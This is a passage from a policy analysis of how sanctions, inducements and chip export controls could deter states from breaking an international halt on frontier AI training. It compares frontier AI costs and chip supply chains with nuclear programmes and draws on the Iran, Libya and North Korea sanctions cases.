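In 2015, however, Khamenei allowed his government to agree to the JCPOA. Iran negotiated again after the American withdrawal, and once more after the United States and Israel had bombed it. So distrust does not rule out an agreement, although it seems to change the terms a government will accept. Libya shipped its equipment abroad and had nothing to withhold when Western governments turned against it. Iran insisted on keeping its enrichment plants and stored its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them,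 which allowed it to rebuild after 2018. A state that expects betrayal will try to keep the means to restart, so the limits it accepts will be easier to reverse.

Zeb describes two ways a promise of relief can fail. The senders may add new demands once the target has met the original ones, or a new government may refuse to honour what the last one agreed. The Security Council's endorsement of the Iran deal did not prevent the second failure in 2018, when the United States left. The snapback clause protected the other parties if Iran cheated, but Iran's only remedy for the American withdrawal was to stop complying.

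Iran told IAEA members in November that it had no solid guarantee that information from inspections would not help the United States choose targets, according to Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The argument is convenient for a government with uranium to hide, but it is not absurd after two bombing campaigns. An AI regime would raise the same worry. The MIRI draft allows military strikes on AI hardware, so a government that declared its data centres would be giving the other members a list of targets.

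### Inducements compared with sanctions alone

Recent research mostly favours combining penalties with rewards. Armend Bekaj, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, puts the success rate of sanctions alone at around 20 to 30 percent. In *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, he counts only Libya and South Africa as states that voluntarily abandoned weapons programmes after major nuclear-related sanctions. He recommends pairing clear criteria for lifting sanctions with aid, trade, recognition or security guarantees, and having a way to restore the penalties if the target cheats.

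Libya is an awkward case for his figure because it was offered normal relations and also had reason to fear an invasion. If Libya counts as evidence for combining threats with rewards, the success rate of sanctions alone is below 20 to 30 percent. There are also too few cases to measure how much difference rewards make. A government willing to bargain is more likely to receive an offer, so deals with rewards could look successful even if the rewards added little.

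In the 2025 book that Davenport reviews, David Cortright and Thomas Biersteker argue that penalties without engagement isolate a government and close off chances to bargain. They suggest adding inducements such as investment guarantees to sanctions relief. Another chapter finds that a mix of American pressure and incentives influenced West Germany's decision to join the NPT in 1969. West Germany was an ally that relied on American troops, so this mix may work less well on a rival. The book's contributors call for more research on inducements and on the order in which to use rewards and penalties.

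### What an AI regime could offer

A reward adds a term to the left-hand side of the deterrence formula. Let B be the value of the reward to the government, and s the extra chance that it will receive and keep the reward if it complies. The condition becomes:

(p − r) × L + s × B > q × V − K

The reward B must be something beyond relief from the threatened sanctions, which L already includes. s is close to zero if the government expects to get the reward whatever it does, as Coe argues Pakistan did in the 1980s, or if it expects the senders to break their promise.

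For the invented small state that had nearly finished its project, completion was worth $145 billion and the expected loss from sanctions was $70 billion. If s were 0.8, a reward worth $100 billion would be enough to stop it, because 0.8 × $100 billion plus the $70 billion loss is $150 billion. If s were 0.5, the reward would have to be worth more than $150 billion.

Besides supervised computing and help with monitoring costs, MIRI's post on states that stay outside an agreement proposes access to safe AI applications and paid positions in safer research for former AI developers. These jobs would make the developers more expensive for a holdout to hire. The post cites Iran as a precedent because other states sabotaged its nuclear programme, but omits the 2015 deal, which restrained the programme by agreement for more than three years.

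Supervised computing could be valuable to a country with few chips of its own. But many countries can already rent computing power from American or Chinese firms. For them, keeping that access mainly means avoiding a penalty, so also counting it as a reward would count it twice. To add to B, the coalition would have to offer more than the market does, such as subsidised capacity or a data centre on the recipient's territory. The coalition could also switch off remote access in minutes, which makes this reward easier to cancel than Iran's oil waivers.

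A safe model would be harder to take back if the coalition handed over its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The government could then run the model on its own chips even if relations soured, and could secretly train it further for purposes the agreement forbids. So the coalition would probably prefer to keep the weights and sell access, which would leave the government dependent on the coalition's goodwill.

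A government that wants frontier AI for military reasons may care more about security than about either of these. MIRI's post includes no security guarantees. The United States and China could jointly promise not to attack the declared data centres of a state that complies, and to defend it against coercion by a state that builds in secret. Ukraine's experience would give governments reason to doubt such a promise. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. A promise limited to AI would also leave a government exposed to punishment over other disputes, as Gaddafi was.

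Miller's suggestions for making American promises more believable could apply to an AI agreement. He recommends consulting Congress early so that Republicans and Democrats both have a stake in the deal, using export credits to help deliver relief promptly, and putting non-proliferation ahead of other disputes. Giving an AI agreement the same priority would mean that a state could keep its access to supervised chips while the coalition punished it for something else. American politicians would find that hard to accept, and Chinese politicians might too.

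The payments after Lockerbie suggest another method, in which each side takes a small step and can stop if the other does not follow. For example, a coalition could install chips in stages as inspectors confirmed that the recipient had closed its own prohibited projects. Involving several sponsors would not be enough by itself. The five other powers that stayed in the JCPOA after 2018 could not replace what Iran lost, because their companies feared American penalties. A reward would be safer for the recipient if other members could keep supplying it without American banks or chips, or if the recipient already had it on its own soil.

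## What a frontier AI project costs beside a nuclear weapons programme

The sanctions record above comes from nuclear programmes and may not carry over to AI, partly because of cost. In the inequality, cost is K, which a government subtracts from what it hopes to gain. Cost also limits which states can defect, since a state that cannot raise the money does not need deterring.

### What the bomb has cost

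The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* gives $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, depending on how the sum is converted. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge took 63 percent of the money and the plutonium works at Hanford took 21 percent. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons, took only 4 percent. The Americans did not know which method of enriching uranium would work, so they built plants for three at once. Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible and could often copy a method.

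In *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a state working openly, with no international controls in its way, could build a minimal programme making one nuclear bomb a year for about $200 million, or roughly $450 million in today's prices. The estimate does not include a missile to carry the bomb. A larger secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much and might still fail or be discovered.

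Iraq spent many billions of dollars on its nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. One chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study puts this at 10 to 20 times the minimum cost, while another, *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts it at more than 20 times. Iraq paid for several enrichment methods, duplicate buildings and concealment. The office thought that few other countries of concern could match this spending, though Iran probably could. Pakistan saved money on its centrifuge plant by using blueprints and purchase orders stolen from a Dutch factory, but no budget would show that saving.

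South Africa's figures look very low. *South Africa and the affordable bomb*, an article from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that the state arms company Armscor spent about 10 million rand a year on the weapons in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million a year at the end of the programme. A new complex and improvements to the old one cost another 36 million rand. The staff grew from about 100 to 300. The article converts the later yearly budget to between $5.9 million and $7.4 million, but these figures are too low because it uses the exchange rate of the mid-1990s, when the rand was worth far less than a decade earlier. More importantly, Armscor's budget did not include the enrichment plant, which another state body built and ran, and making the uranium was the hard part of the programme, as it was in the Manhattan Project.

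Estimates of the cost of North Korea's nuclear programme vary widely. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean state think tank, put it at $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion over 50 years, according to The Citizen's *North Korea spends billions on developing nukes as people starve*. That includes $600 million to $700 million for reactors, fuel plants and a uranium refinery, and $200 million to $400 million for enrichment. The institute also expected each further nuclear test to cost $110 million to $160 million. Six tests at that price would push the sum above the institute's total, so the earlier tests were presumably cheaper.

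An earlier South Korean government analysis put the cost of North Korea's nuclear programme at $1.1 billion to $3.2 billion, according to *Despite poverty, sanctions, North Korea nuclear program thrives with low-cost labor* (The Japan Times, 2016). The upper end of a similar range includes missiles, according to *Less than 1 aircraft carrier?* (The Morung Express). An unnamed expert quoted in *3,000 experts run NK nuclear program* (Lee, 2012) put the cost at at least $6.58 billion.

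The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates that North Korea spent up to $642 million on nuclear weapons in 2021 alone (Inquirer's *North Korea spent as much as $642 million on nukes in 2021*). Three years at that rate would exceed the South Korean institute's total for half a century. ICAN starts from national income and assumes that North Korea spends about a third of it on defence, and that 6 percent of the defence budget goes to nuclear weapons (Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Estimated to Spend $620 Million on Nuclear Development Last Year*). The institute instead added up the cost of plants and tests, which probably leaves out routine costs. ICAN's estimate is only as accurate as its two percentages, which are old and uncertain. Both methods also have to put a price on the labour of workers whom the state hardly pays.

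None of these estimates includes the damage from sanctions, which could be far larger. North Korea's exports fell by about $2.6 billion between 2016 and 2018, more than the institute's estimate for the entire programme. Iran's oil exports fell by about 1.4 million barrels a day between 2011 and 2013. At around $100 a barrel, the price at the time, that was worth some $50 billion a year, more than twice the top of the 1993 range for a secret programme in today's prices. Building the weapons was not the main expense for either government, so the low price of a nuclear programme explains little about why sanctions failed.

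### What frontier AI costs

An AI project's largest physical expense is its chips. Scher and colleagues' figures imply a 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, so ten thousand would cost about $310 million. At the speed the MIRI drafters assume, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in just under four months. That is a hundred times the draft treaty's maximum and five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Real training runs lose more time to faults and to moving data between chips, so a government should expect to buy more chips or wait longer.

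An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. A site with 10,000 chips would need about 14 megawatts, and one with 100,000 about 140 megawatts. Governments have announced far larger sites. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an American agreement with the United Arab Emirates, announced in May 2025, for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. Under the agreement, the UAE was expected to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, which would cost about $16 billion annually at the price of an H100, and newer chips cost more. A parallel arrangement with Saudi Arabia included more than $80 billion of AI investment in both directions.

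Besides a single training run, a developer pays for failed experiments, data, researchers and the chips used to answer users' questions. Staff numbers vary at least as much among AI developers as among nuclear programmes. DeepSeek had roughly 200 employees when it released its R1 model in January 2025, while the largest American laboratories employ thousands. North Korea had about 3,000 nuclear specialists, according to Lee's source.

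The table compares each total cost with one year's gross domestic product (GDP) in three economies, using round figures close to the GDPs of Jordan, Saudi Arabia and China, although a state would normally spread the cost over several years. The chip rows exclude buildings, power and staff.

| Project | Cost | Small state, GDP $50 billion | Middle power, GDP $1 trillion | Great power, GDP $20 trillion |
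|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bomb a year, built openly | $0.45 billion | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| Larger secret nuclear programme | $4.5–22.5 billion | 9–45% | 0.5–2.3% | 0.02–0.1% |
| North Korea, low estimate, 50 years | $1.1–1.6 billion | 2–3% | 0.1–0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Manhattan Project | $30–50 billion | 60–100% | 3–5% | 0.15–0.25% |
| 10,000 H100s | $0.31 billion | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
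| 100,000 H100s | $3.1 billion | 6% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 500,000 H100s, every year | $16 billion a year | 31% | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| One frontier run at the top of a 2024 projection | $50 billion | 100% | 5% | 0.25% |

A modest AI cluster costs less than a minimal bomb programme, and 100,000 chips cost less than the cheapest secret programme of any size. The last row comes from a chart in Egan's study, which draws on work by Paul Scharre, also of CNAS. The chart projects that the cost of training a frontier model will rise from $50 million in 2022 to $50 billion in 2032. Spending would have to double about every year, and by the end one training run would cost as much as the Manhattan Project at the highest conversion. Investors might stop paying long before then.

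### The frontier gets dearer and yesterday's frontier gets cheaper

Staying at the frontier costs more each year because the leaders keep building larger models. Matching an earlier frontier model, however, gets cheaper over time because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A follower also knows which approach worked. DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1 came out. Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's knowledge, possibly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips to run the model can use it without paying to train it.

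Egan estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, close to the threefold reduction that Scher and colleagues use. The table applies both rates to a hypothetical capability that cost $1 billion to train in 2025. It also applies a slower rate, halving every 14 months, to show what happens if the published figures are too optimistic.

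| Year | Halving every 8 months | Three times cheaper each year | Halving every 14 months (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 2026 | $354 million | $333 million | $552 million |
| 2027 | $125 million | $111 million | $305 million |
| 2028 | $44 million | $37 million | $168 million |
| 2029 | $16 million | $12 million | $93 million |
| 2030 | $5.5 million | $4.1 million | $51 million |

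These estimates assume that a government will spend 0.1 percent of one year's GDP on the training run. The great power and the middle power can both afford it in 2025. The small state, with $50 million to spend, can afford it in 2028 at either published rate, or around the end of 2030 at the slower rate. A country with a GDP of $10 billion would have to wait until 2030 at the published rates, or about 2033 at the slower rate. About twenty economies exceed $1 trillion and roughly ninety exceed $50 billion, so at the published rates the number of states able to pay would more than quadruple between 2025 and 2028.

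These dates are probably too early for a complete project. Better algorithms do not make engineers or buildings cheaper, and a $4 million training run would still need a team that knows how to do it. A holdout that could not rent chips abroad would also have to buy a whole cluster, even if it needed the machines for only a few weeks. Ten thousand H100s would cost much more than most of the later sums in the table.

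But the calculation leaves out improvements in chips. If the price of a given amount of compute also fell by 30 percent a year, the total cost would fall about fourfold each year. At the published rates, the training run would then cost $54 million to $61 million in 2027, still slightly more than the small state can spend, and about $13 million to $15 million in 2028. The country with a GDP of $10 billion could afford it in 2029 instead of 2030. A state under a chip ban would miss most of that gain, because it comes from buying newer hardware. It could still use the better algorithms, which spread through papers, published code and people who change jobs.

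### How reliable is the rate of decline?

Extending the published rates to 2030 assumes that algorithms will keep improving as before. Those rates come from a period in which many companies competed, employees moved between them and laboratories published much of their work. A regime that halted frontier training would change those conditions, and the MIRI draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. If the restrictions worked, the cost of a given capability might fall much more slowly. The published rates can't be used to estimate how much more slowly, because they come from a period without such restrictions.

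The measurements compare the compute needed for training runs that reach similar scores, so they also leave out the large amount of compute that researchers used on experiments to find the savings. A follower can use the results without repeating those experiments, but a state that wants to move ahead has to run its own. The rate may therefore be roughly right for a state that copies known methods but too high for one that has to discover new ones.

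Egan disputes some commentators' conclusion that falling costs have made compute, and therefore control over it, less important. She argues that models like DeepSeek's fit the known trend and that pushing the frontier forward still takes exponentially more compute. She quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his remark shows that money is only one of the obstacles to building frontier AI.

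The two sides are mostly describing different projects. A coalition that fears losing a race should watch the rising cost of leading it, while one that fears a particular dangerous capability should watch how fast that capability becomes cheap, even if the state acquiring it is years behind. A halt brings the two concerns closer together because the members stop at a fixed point, so a defector does not have to keep up with a race that costs more every year. It only needs to pass the point where the others stopped, and that becomes cheaper for as long as algorithms improve.

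### Who could defect, and how hard they would be to punish

Few states could afford a run at the top of the projection. A government willing to spend 1 percent of a year's GDP on a $50 billion run would need an economy of $5 trillion, which only the United States, China and perhaps Germany have. A middle power would need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project relative to its economy. High costs therefore leave the regime with few potential defectors to watch, but most of them are the states that sanctions are least likely to sway.

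Cost alone would not deter those states. If the hypothetical great power's project cost twice the assumed $500 billion, it would still be worth $3,000 billion, while sanctions would add an expected loss of only $200 billion.

As training gets cheaper, states that are more vulnerable to sanctions can afford to attempt it. For a state with a $50 billion economy, a loss of 3.3 percent, the average in Hufbauer and colleagues' successful cases, would be about $1.7 billion a year, nearly forty times the price of the example's training run in 2028. The invented small state in the inequality would be deterred even if its project were free, because its expected gain from success is only $50 billion and its extra loss from sanctions is $70 billion. Cheaper training would weaken the threat mainly by letting the state afford more attempts, which would improve its chance of success.

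If a regime cannot tolerate a single violation, many small states that are easy to punish could pose a greater risk than a few rich ones that are not. Suppose that five rich states each have a 10 percent chance of defying the regime, and that forty small states each have a 2 percent chance because the threat of punishment frightens them more. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one rich state defects is about 41 percent, and the chance that at least one small state does is about 55 percent. These probabilities are invented, and one severe punishment might discourage the remaining states.

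Monitoring costs and political effort would also grow. Forty small states would have different suppliers, neighbours and protectors, and the regime's members would have to agree on sanctions each time. As the dangerous capability gets cheaper every year, more governments would be able to afford it, so the regime would probably have to rely increasingly on preventing chip sales and restricting research.

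### Revenue reduces the bill

A nuclear weapon brings in no revenue, although the facilities used to build it sometimes do. South Africa's enrichment plant also made fuel for its research reactor and test fuel for its nuclear power station. After the programme ended, the state converted the weapons workshops to commercial use. These earnings were small compared with the cost of the bomb.

An AI cluster can do paid work whenever it is not training a prohibited model. Renting out 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour for 70 percent of the time would earn about $123 million a year, and electricity at $80 a megawatt-hour would cost about $10 million. The owner would recover the price of the chips in under three years, excluding the cost of staff and buildings. Reserving the cluster for a forbidden training run for four months would still leave earnings of about $80 million that year. A government could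 treat much of the project as an investment it wanted anyway, so K in the inequality should be the project's cost minus these earnings.

The rental price is an assumption, and the income depends on finding customers. A holdout might lose foreign customers to sanctions, and MIRI's proposed ban on importing AI services from non-party states is aimed at this income. Losing exports would raise a small country's net cost the most, because it has fewer domestic businesses to serve. China or the United States could rent out a large cluster to domestic customers. The chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so an owner has only a few years to earn back the money. After that, a state cut off from new chips would have to use old hardware to compete for customers.

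## Dependence on imported chips and chipmaking tools

A government that can pay for a frontier AI project still needs someone to sell it the chips. Making an advanced AI chip takes five main stages, each dominated by companies in a handful of countries. A coalition that included those countries could refuse to supply any state outside it.

### From design to finished chip

American companies design nearly all AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5 percent of the total for the five companies counted in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000, bringing the American share to 97 percent. Huawei, the only Chinese company in the count, shipped 132,000.

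None of the four American companies makes its own chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry company is TSMC of Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC at 75 percent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung of South Korea at 6 percent and SMIC of China at 5 percent. TrendForce, another market research firm, put TSMC at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover many kinds of chips, including those for phones and cars. MIRI says that TSMC makes almost all AI processors, in only a couple of plants. One plant in Arizona already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Lahiri (2026) reports in *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, so the United States is starting to gain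 some domestic control over this stage.

TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that makes these machines. Japanese companies supply other essential chipmaking equipment and materials.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, therefore had more than four-fifths of the market. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent, so shares can shift quickly within this small group.

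The last stage is packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a single base. TSMC leads here too, with its CoWoS process. The market research firm IDC (2026) reported in March that TSMC was raising its packaging capacity to 125,000 wafers a month and that excess orders were still going to other packagers. Among them, the Taiwanese group ASE/SPIL contributed most to growth in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research (2025). Demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026.

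China's strength is in an earlier stage of the supply chain, mineral refining. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70 percent, according to International Energy Agency data cited in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026). These include gallium, graphite and rare earths, which chipmakers and their suppliers need. A coalition without China could lose access to them. A coalition led by the United States and China would not face that risk, and MIRI expects that no outside country could then make state-of-the-art AI chips.

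### How nuclear supply controls compare

Nuclear programmes need uranium, a way to enrich it or a reactor to turn it into plutonium, and specialised parts for either route. Uranium is the hardest to withhold. One bomb takes about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which a state can extract from five or six tonnes of natural uranium. Mines in more than a dozen countries produce around 60,000 tonnes a year, and some states that wanted a bomb, such as North Korea, had their own ore.

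Reactors are easier to control than chips. Few companies export them, they are hard to hide, and their owners need fuel and servicing for decades. This helped the United States pressure South Korea and Taiwan. But North Korea built its own plutonium reactor. A state without a chip industry has no comparable way to make its own AI chips, because even outdated ones require a very advanced factory.

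Centrifuges fall between these cases. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group maintain two common lists. One covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges, and the other covers dual-use goods such as special steels, vacuum pumps and precision machine tools. The members added the second list in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had bought from foreign companies. Each government issues its own licences, and the group cannot punish a member that ignores the rules. Each dual-use good on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, by a count that Belfield cites, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

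A. Q. Khan's smuggling network took advantage of this wide choice of suppliers. From the late 1980s until 2003 it sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Its members bought materials and machines from companies in several countries, traded through Dubai, and had a factory in Malaysia make thousands of parts. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

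Khan's method of having ordinary engineering workshops make some centrifuge parts from drawings would not work for AI chips, because making an H100 requires a plant that costs tens of billions of dollars. But finished chips are easier to use than centrifuge parts. Libya received large numbers of parts and never had a working enrichment plant, while a smuggled server can start work soon after its new owner connects it. Chip controls are therefore stronger at the factory than after the first sale.

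A holdout also needs only a tiny share of the world's chips. At the speed the MIRI drafters assume, 1,000 H100s could pass their prohibited threshold of 10^24 operations in under twelve days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released in January 2026, estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so 1,000 chips are fewer than one in 15,000. One nuclear bomb needs a similar share of a year's uranium mining, about one part in 11,000. A ban that stopped 99 percent of chip shipments might still let through enough to break the rule, though a model trained just past the threshold would not necessarily be dangerous, since the drafters left a margin.

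### Existing chips and new ones

Denial could push q, the project's chance of success, close to zero for a state that owns no advanced chips. An export ban has less effect on a state that already has a large data centre, because it blocks new chips but doesn't remove the ones the state already has.

Suppose a state holds 100,000 H100-equivalents when the coalition stops all sales, loses 10 percent of its remaining chips to failure each year, and cannot replace them. The 10 percent rate is illustrative, and the real rate would depend on heat, workload and spare parts. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) estimates that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a likely range of 2.7 to 4.1. The table extends that growth for five years from 15 million H100-equivalents and assumes that the frontier developers' clusters grow at the same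 rate.

The last column also accounts for better algorithms, assuming the compute needed halves every eight months (Egan's rate). It shows how many H100s the state would have needed at the start to match what its remaining chips can do now.

| Years after the ban | Chips still working | World stock | State's position relative to the frontier (start = 100) | Equivalent in H100s at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
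| 0 | 100,000 | 15 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 50 million | 27 | 255,000 |
| 2 | 81,000 | 163 million | 7.4 | 648,000 |
| 3 | 72,900 | 539 million | 2.0 | 1.6 million |
| 4 | 65,600 | 1.8 billion | 0.55 | 4.2 million |
| 5 | 59,000 | 5.9 billion | 0.15 | 10.7 million |

Within two years, the state loses more than 90 percent of its position relative to the leaders, mostly because everyone else keeps buying chips. Chip failures contribute little. If no chips failed, the state's position after five years would be 0.26 instead of 0.15. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* finds a similar pattern worldwide. Even if chips lasted forever, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute.

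Growth is unlikely to continue at this rate for five more years. If each H100-equivalent used as much power as an H100 and its share of the data centre, 5.9 billion of them would need more than twice the electricity the world now generates. Newer chips do more work per watt, but probably not enough to close the gap. If growth were 2.7-fold a year, the low end of the published range, the state's position would still fall to 0.41, a severe decline.

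In absolute terms, the state becomes much more capable. After five years, its remaining chips can do the work of 107 times as many H100s as it started with. If algorithms improved more slowly, halving the compute needed every 14 months, the gain would still be more than elevenfold. The state's capability would decline only if algorithms improved by less than about 11 percent a year, too little to offset chip failures.

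Which measure matters depends on whether the agreement lets the frontier keep moving. If it does, the fourth column supports Belfield's view that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. Under the MIRI draft the frontier stops, so a stockpile keeps most of its value. MIRI expects wear and obsolescence to gradually shrink the stock of hardware outside the coalition. At a 10 percent annual failure rate, though, 100,000 chips would take about 44 years to fall to 1,000, and even at 30 percent it would take about 13 years.

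A government that expected a ban would therefore have good reason to buy early. In the example, its whole stock equals only about 2 percent of what the five companies shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Negotiating a treaty would probably take years, and much of it would happen in public. Unless the main suppliers limited sales while they negotiated, the threat of a ban could encourage governments to build stockpiles that would make the ban less effective.

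### How a ban leaks

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips past American controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. A year earlier, Belfield had written that most assessments considered such diversion relatively small. Even 10,000 smuggled chips a year would keep the stock of the state in the example from shrinking, because they would replace every chip lost at a 10 percent annual failure rate.

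China is an unusually attractive customer for chip smugglers because it has a large budget and close ties to Asian trading centres. A small, poor holdout would probably receive far fewer chips. It would also have fewer places to put them, which foreign intelligence services could watch more closely.

A state can also rent computing power in another country. This is easier to block, because a few firms own most of the capacity. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government could order them to refuse a customer, and it has already restricted Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The remaining 29 percent still comes to more than 4 million H100-equivalents, spread among many owners. But a renter keeps no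 chips, so it loses all its rented computing power when the provider ends its access.

Copied model weights are harder to deal with because they let a state skip the training run. Some developers publish their weights, and others could have theirs stolen. In 2024, Belfield said that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not the most capable states. A chip ban would still limit how many copies of a stolen model the state could run at once, which matters for commercial or military use.

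Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a state needs. The MIRI draft would try to slow algorithmic progress by making it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or publish the banned research anywhere. MIRI accepts that progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to get that far. This is plausible for a state working alone, but less so for one that can read papers from laboratories elsewhere or hire their former staff.

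### Which governments would have to take part

According to Belfield, companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold the critical steps in the chip supply chain. If a holdout wants to buy finished chips, American companies and Taiwan's foundries matter most, along with every country where someone might resell used servers. If it wants to build its own chip industry, it needs ASML's machines and Japanese equipment, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could block those sales even if Washington did nothing.

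Taiwan's political status would complicate an agreement led by the United States and China. Beijing claims the island as part of China and objects when other governments treat it as a state. The coalition would almost certainly need Taiwan's cooperation, because its government licenses TSMC's exports. Members would therefore need an arrangement that let Taiwan apply the rules without formally joining as a country.

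Existing controls on chips and chipmaking tools mostly depend on each government's own licensing rules. The broadest attempt to coordinate them is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel (VOA, 2026). It has since grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The Netherlands is on the June 2026 list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so all five key suppliers now belong.

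On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The Netherlands, where the EUV machines are made, and Taiwan, where most AI processors are made, did not sign. In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, the signatories agree on broad definitions of the technology and infrastructure they want to protect. They also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands.

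The Pax Silica declaration contains no common list of controlled goods, no penalties and no binding duties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is also voluntary, but its members agree on what to control. Pax Silica may move toward such an agreement, since its signatories intend to set up working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security. In November these groups were still proposals, and participants discussed what they could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

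Members may also be unwilling to choose sides. Days after signing, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China, and Singapore's prime minister promoted cooperation with Beijing on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a 37-member body that China launched in July 2026, The Standard reported. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the declaration by criticising closed and exclusive groupings.

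Pax Silica's purpose is a more serious problem for an AI regime. Washington set it up to reduce dependence on suppliers that could exert pressure, most obviously China, whereas the MIRI draft would need China as a co-sponsor. The working relationships among export officials could help such a regime, but China would be unlikely to accept rules that its rivals had written partly to keep technology away from it.

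### Which states denial could stop, and for how long

Chip denial alone could probably stop a state that has few or no advanced chips and no domestic chip industry, but only for a limited time. A capability that requires 10^26 operations when the ban begins would take 10,000 H100s about four months. If the compute required falls threefold each year, 1,000 H100s could do the same work in that time after about two years, and 100 after about four. If it halves every 14 months, those reductions would take about four and eight years. Scher and colleagues doubt that intelligence services could reliably find sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, so the ban would become much harder to enforce after about two to four years. Effective limits on research could extend that period.

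The time a state would need to build frontier AI also depends on enforcement. If the state could wait for better algorithms, it would need fewer than 10,000 smuggled chips, and a single transfer of a few thousand could be enough. Denial works best against a poor, easily monitored state that is not on good terms with any owner of a large data centre.

Denying chips would not stop a state that has already imported tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as the Gulf states plan to. Such a state could pass the MIRI draft's threshold within hours or days of deciding to, and its chips would remain useful for a decade or more. If others kept racing, though, it would probably be unable to lead after two or three years without new chips. The threat of losing future chips might still deter a government that valued them more than one forbidden model, but only if the state could keep buying chips by complying.

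Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are less exposed to a ban than other importers because they can retaliate by withholding what they supply, although none of them could currently make a complete AI chip alone. A ban would have the least effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and would be less reliable against China, which already makes some of its own.

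## How sanctioned states learn to make what they are denied

A ban on chip exports cuts a country off from foreign suppliers, which slows any project that needs chips. It also frees local chipmakers from foreign competition. This second effect is slower, but it can leave the country with its own chip industry, and the coalition can then no longer deny it chips.

### How a ban creates customers for local makers

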